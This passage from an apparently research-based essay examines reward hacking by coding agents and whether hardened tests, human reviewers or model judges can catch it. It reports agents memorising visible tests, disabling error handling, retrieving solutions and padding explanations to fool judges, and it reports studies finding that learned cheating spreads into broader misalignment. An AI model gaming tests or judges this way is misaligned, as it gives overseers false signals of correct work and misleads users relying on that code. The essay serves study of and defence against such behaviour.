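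The first three variants don't require an aim to deceive, so they can all describe honest passes. The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own, but it includes a milder case that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. In the story behind the name, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them for the money. The breeders responded to a badly designed incentive, much as the Microsoft agents did when they built a working demo around an unused library.

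*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left the adversarial variant out of its experiments because its models weren't capable enough to manipulate their reward. It warned that its results might not hold for models that could. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), frontier models have since manipulated their reward on coding tasks, and the benchmark's checks treat the agent's code as potentially hostile.

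*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising a faulty measure can be useless or harmful, depending on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If huge errors are common enough, pushing the measure higher can make the real outcome worse. By that reasoning, a test suite that misses many small formatting mistakes could be a safer reward than one that occasionally misses a severe security hole.

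### The case for hardening

Engineers who harden tests treat each gap as a fault they can find and fix. Abrich found that AppWorld's tests accept a duplicate payment request. The tests had the same weakness in a task about queuing songs. For each kind of task, Abrich added one check that counts the new records. The added checks rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs, as well as all 13 of the earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted.

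The gap was narrow as well as easy to close. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out requested work or entered a wrong value. They missed only unrequested extras, but Abrich chose the changes after reading the tests, so the contrast partly reflects his choices. The repair didn't catch every extra. In one of the 13 accepted runs, the agent had started playing music that nobody had asked for, and both the old and new tests passed it.

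*Multi-step SWE* hardens its tests in advance. Some of its tasks use public, official test suites, so the benchmark also runs altered versions whose expected results no agent has seen. When agents build an interpreter for the Lua programming language, the tests include programs that must stop with an error. Without these programs, an interpreter that ignores every error would pass by running each program to the end. The tests catch this failure whether the agent disabled the errors deliberately or forgot to implement them.

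*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better visible tests help on larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For example, one agent's database passed every visible test for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but only 35 per cent of the hidden tests. Its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

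Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combine features. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that richer tests help when an agent could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

The paper calls the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which overstates what it measured. The hidden tests are harder than the visible ones, so an agent that was honestly trying could also do worse on them. In the paper's own inspection, deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that didn't work together or from missed edge cases.

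### A theorem about unhackable rewards

Hardening can reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it can produce a perfectly safe reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a substitute reward, or proxy, can never lower the true reward. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, a proxy is hackable when some pair of policies satisfies

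J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the real outcome worse.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does. Any increase in the proxy score then adds at least 1 point for the owner, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1, so the owner's total can't fall.

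That guarantee fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days, while another cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days. The proxy gives the second policy a higher score, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the first, by 1.5 to 0.6.

The theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an "open set", roughly a region in which every action's probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats every policy as equally good. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best possible are considered.

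A finite set of policies does allow useful unhackable proxies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each action occurs in each state) not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes between the policies ranks them in one order or its exact reverse, so no simpler proxy is possible.

A language model samples its output from probabilities that training adjusts, so the finite case gives little reassurance. A coding task with a length limit can meet the theorem's assumptions if the "state" is everything written so far. Suppose a model writes a correct leap-year function 50 per cent of the time and the wrong "divisible by 4" version, which also passes the tests, 20 per cent of the time. Its other attempts fail, so its pass rate is 70 per cent. If training changed those shares to 40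 and 50 per cent, the pass rate would rise to 90 per cent even though fewer programs were correct. One wrong program that passes the tests is enough to make such a change possible.

It isn't enough to make the change likely. GRPO gives the correct and faulty versions the same credit when both appear in a group, and Zhang found no growth in false acceptances during small-scale training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts trivial reversals as much as disastrous ones, and it includes reversals that training would probably never find. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect proxy that is simpler than the goal, but not one that is good enough for a particular model and amount of training. Skalse and colleagues still recommend validating a trained policy before deploying it.

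### Whether a fixed suite can keep up

The practical argument against relying on a fixed test suite is that models keep improving. The Qwen Team, which trains the Qwen models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Intent is never fully written down, and a stronger model finds more ways to pass the tests without doing what was intended. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve.

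Two theoretical papers also treat the problem as structural. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues against treating reward hacking as a series of separate faults to patch. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to reducing complex human values to a simple signal, such as pass or fail. Anthropic reports that, in its own training, reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. It says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour.

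The Qwen Team's results could equally support hardening. The team used one model to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and it monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents solved through illegitimate shortcuts fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, and the share they solved cleanly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The checks worked on the models of the time, and the dispute is about how long such checks will keep working.

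Greater capability seems to affect honest and deliberate failures differently. In SpecBench, nearly all models scored close to the maximum on visible tests, but stronger models did better on hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which observable hacking appeared only above a certain model size, once the models could predict what the evaluator would accept. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the tests to miss, but it is also better at predicting what the tests will accept. Results on one kind of failure therefore don't show how greater capability will affect the other.

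Larger tasks make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores on SpecBench grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21. Longer searches didn't reliably help. In one run, the search program discarded a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It kept a program that had memorised the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those and none of the hidden ones.

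### Adding reviewers and model judges

The Qwen Team compares checks by whether they can run at the scale of training, reflect the user's intent and resist exploitation. It argues that unit tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit but cover only "a thin layer of intent". Language models can judge more of the intent at scale, but a stronger model may learn to fool them. Human experts judge intent well and are hard to fool, but they can't review millions of training attempts.

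The project maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, which shows that people notice things tests miss. The evidence on model judges is more mixed, and many of the results depend on who wrote the code.

In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised small models' mistakes far better than its own. Two other models also scored the small models' programs without running them. In random pairs of one correct and one falsely accepted program, GPT-5.6 scored the correct program higher about 96 per cent of the time, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro did so about 79 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 had reviewed part of the project earlier, which may have helped it. When DeepSeek and MiMo judged their own and each other's programs, the figure was between 59 and 64 per cent for every combination, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

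DeepSeek and MiMo did about equally badly on each other's code, so the difficulty of seeing a strong model's mistakes is a likelier explanation than judges favouring their own work, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out favouritism. Even the judges' small success may be partly due to recognising troublesome problems instead of faulty code, because most of the wrong programs came from problems with no correct program to compare.

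Judges also do better on some questions than on others. The Qwen Team compared its model judge with human labels for SWE-bench-style tasks. The judge's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.7 per cent for deciding whether the instructions were clear but 81.2 per cent for deciding whether the tests matched them. Only the second question matters for false acceptances, and answering it requires working out what the tests leave unchecked.

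Zhao and colleagues cite two benchmarks on detecting deliberate cheating. On one, model judges detected it better than hidden tests did. On the other, GPT-5.2 detected only 63 per cent of cases. These results don't show how well judges find honest mistakes, which look like ordinary code, whereas cheating often leaves visible traces such as stored answers.

A model can also exploit a judge that supplies its reward. When Le and colleagues had a model revise its code to satisfy a judge that checked it for security holes, the judge approved many more programs, but the number passing the hidden tests did not increase. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a better result in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where they trained small models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. They could calculate the true reward exactly because a program could work out which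 facts had decided the outcome.

One flawed reward checked only that the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant facts, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. By the end of training, the explanations scored 0.94 out of 1 on this reward, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact reward, the true score rose to 0.871. Using a language model judge did no measurable harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones despite its errors. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since training lasted only 150 steps and the model had 4 billion parameters.

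A judge can be harder to fool if it uses the program instead of reading it. The Qwen Team scores web pages against a rubric, a written list of criteria for function, layout and appearance. Judges that only read the code tended to reward length, so the team added a judge that operates the page in a browser. The Microsoft agents' demos would probably have passed that judge too, so the rubric would also need a criterion about the library.

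### Honest mistakes and learned cheating

The Qwen Team distinguishes between code that passes because the tests are poor and code that passes because the agent actively exploited a leak. Adding a missing test case can expose an honest mistake, but catching active exploitation may require monitoring what the agent did before it submitted the code. In the team's training data, attempts in which the agent retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. A pass-or-fail reward would reinforce that behaviour even if the final code were correct.

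Zhang recounts a 2025 Anthropic study, which found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks could become misaligned much more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside a company's production training, as its title indicates.

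*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another such experiment, with Llama-3.3-70B. Its 103 coding problems had deliberately incorrect tests and weaknesses that let the model pass by cheating. Before this training, some versions of the model read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. Control models trained in an environment without the weaknesses. Comparing them with the other models helps separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning in general, but it doesn't show what rewarding honest mistakes would do.

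Honest mistakes may be less likely to lead to broader misbehaviour. People recognise disabling a check as cheating, so a model that does it may come to act like a cheat in other situations, whereas a leap-year function that gets 1900 wrong is only bad code. Zhang points out that such errors lack the meaning that seems to drive the wider effect, but his experiment measured programming ability and didn't test for broader misbehaviour.

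Arunkumar and colleagues studied a slightly closer case. Their model's padding wasn't tampering, and it carried over from artificial access rules to 14 real ones. So a flawed habit that is rewarded can spread to new tasks of the same kind. They didn't test whether the model also became deceptive or harmful.

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model on the same problems. One copy would earn rewards for honest mistakes that the unit tests miss, another for cheating, and the third only for correct work. Researchers would then check all three for misbehaviour outside programming. If only the copy rewarded for cheating got worse, weak tests would mainly be a code-quality problem, and developers could concentrate their alignment work on preventing tampering.

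### Evidence that would favour each position

The most useful experiment on hardening would repeat Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests with larger models, longer training runs and whole software projects. The final judgement would have to be independent of both test suites, and could come from people reviewing a random sample of accepted programs. If careful reviewers found no wrong programs in a sample of 300, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all accepted programs were wrong.

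If that rate stayed low as models and training runs grew, with only occasional repairs to the tests, that would support hardening. A suite that worked for one generation of models but failed for the next would support the opposing view, especially if the reward kept rising while the reviewers' verdicts got worse. HumanEval's original tests accepted a much larger share of GPT-4's wrong programs than of a weak model's, which suggests this could happen, although those models never trained on the tests.

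The case for adding reviewers would be strongest if they kept finding serious faults in code that had passed well-hardened tests. Model judges should be evaluated on code from models as capable as themselves. Training on their verdicts would also have to improve independent human reviewers' opinions of the code, not just the judges' own scores.
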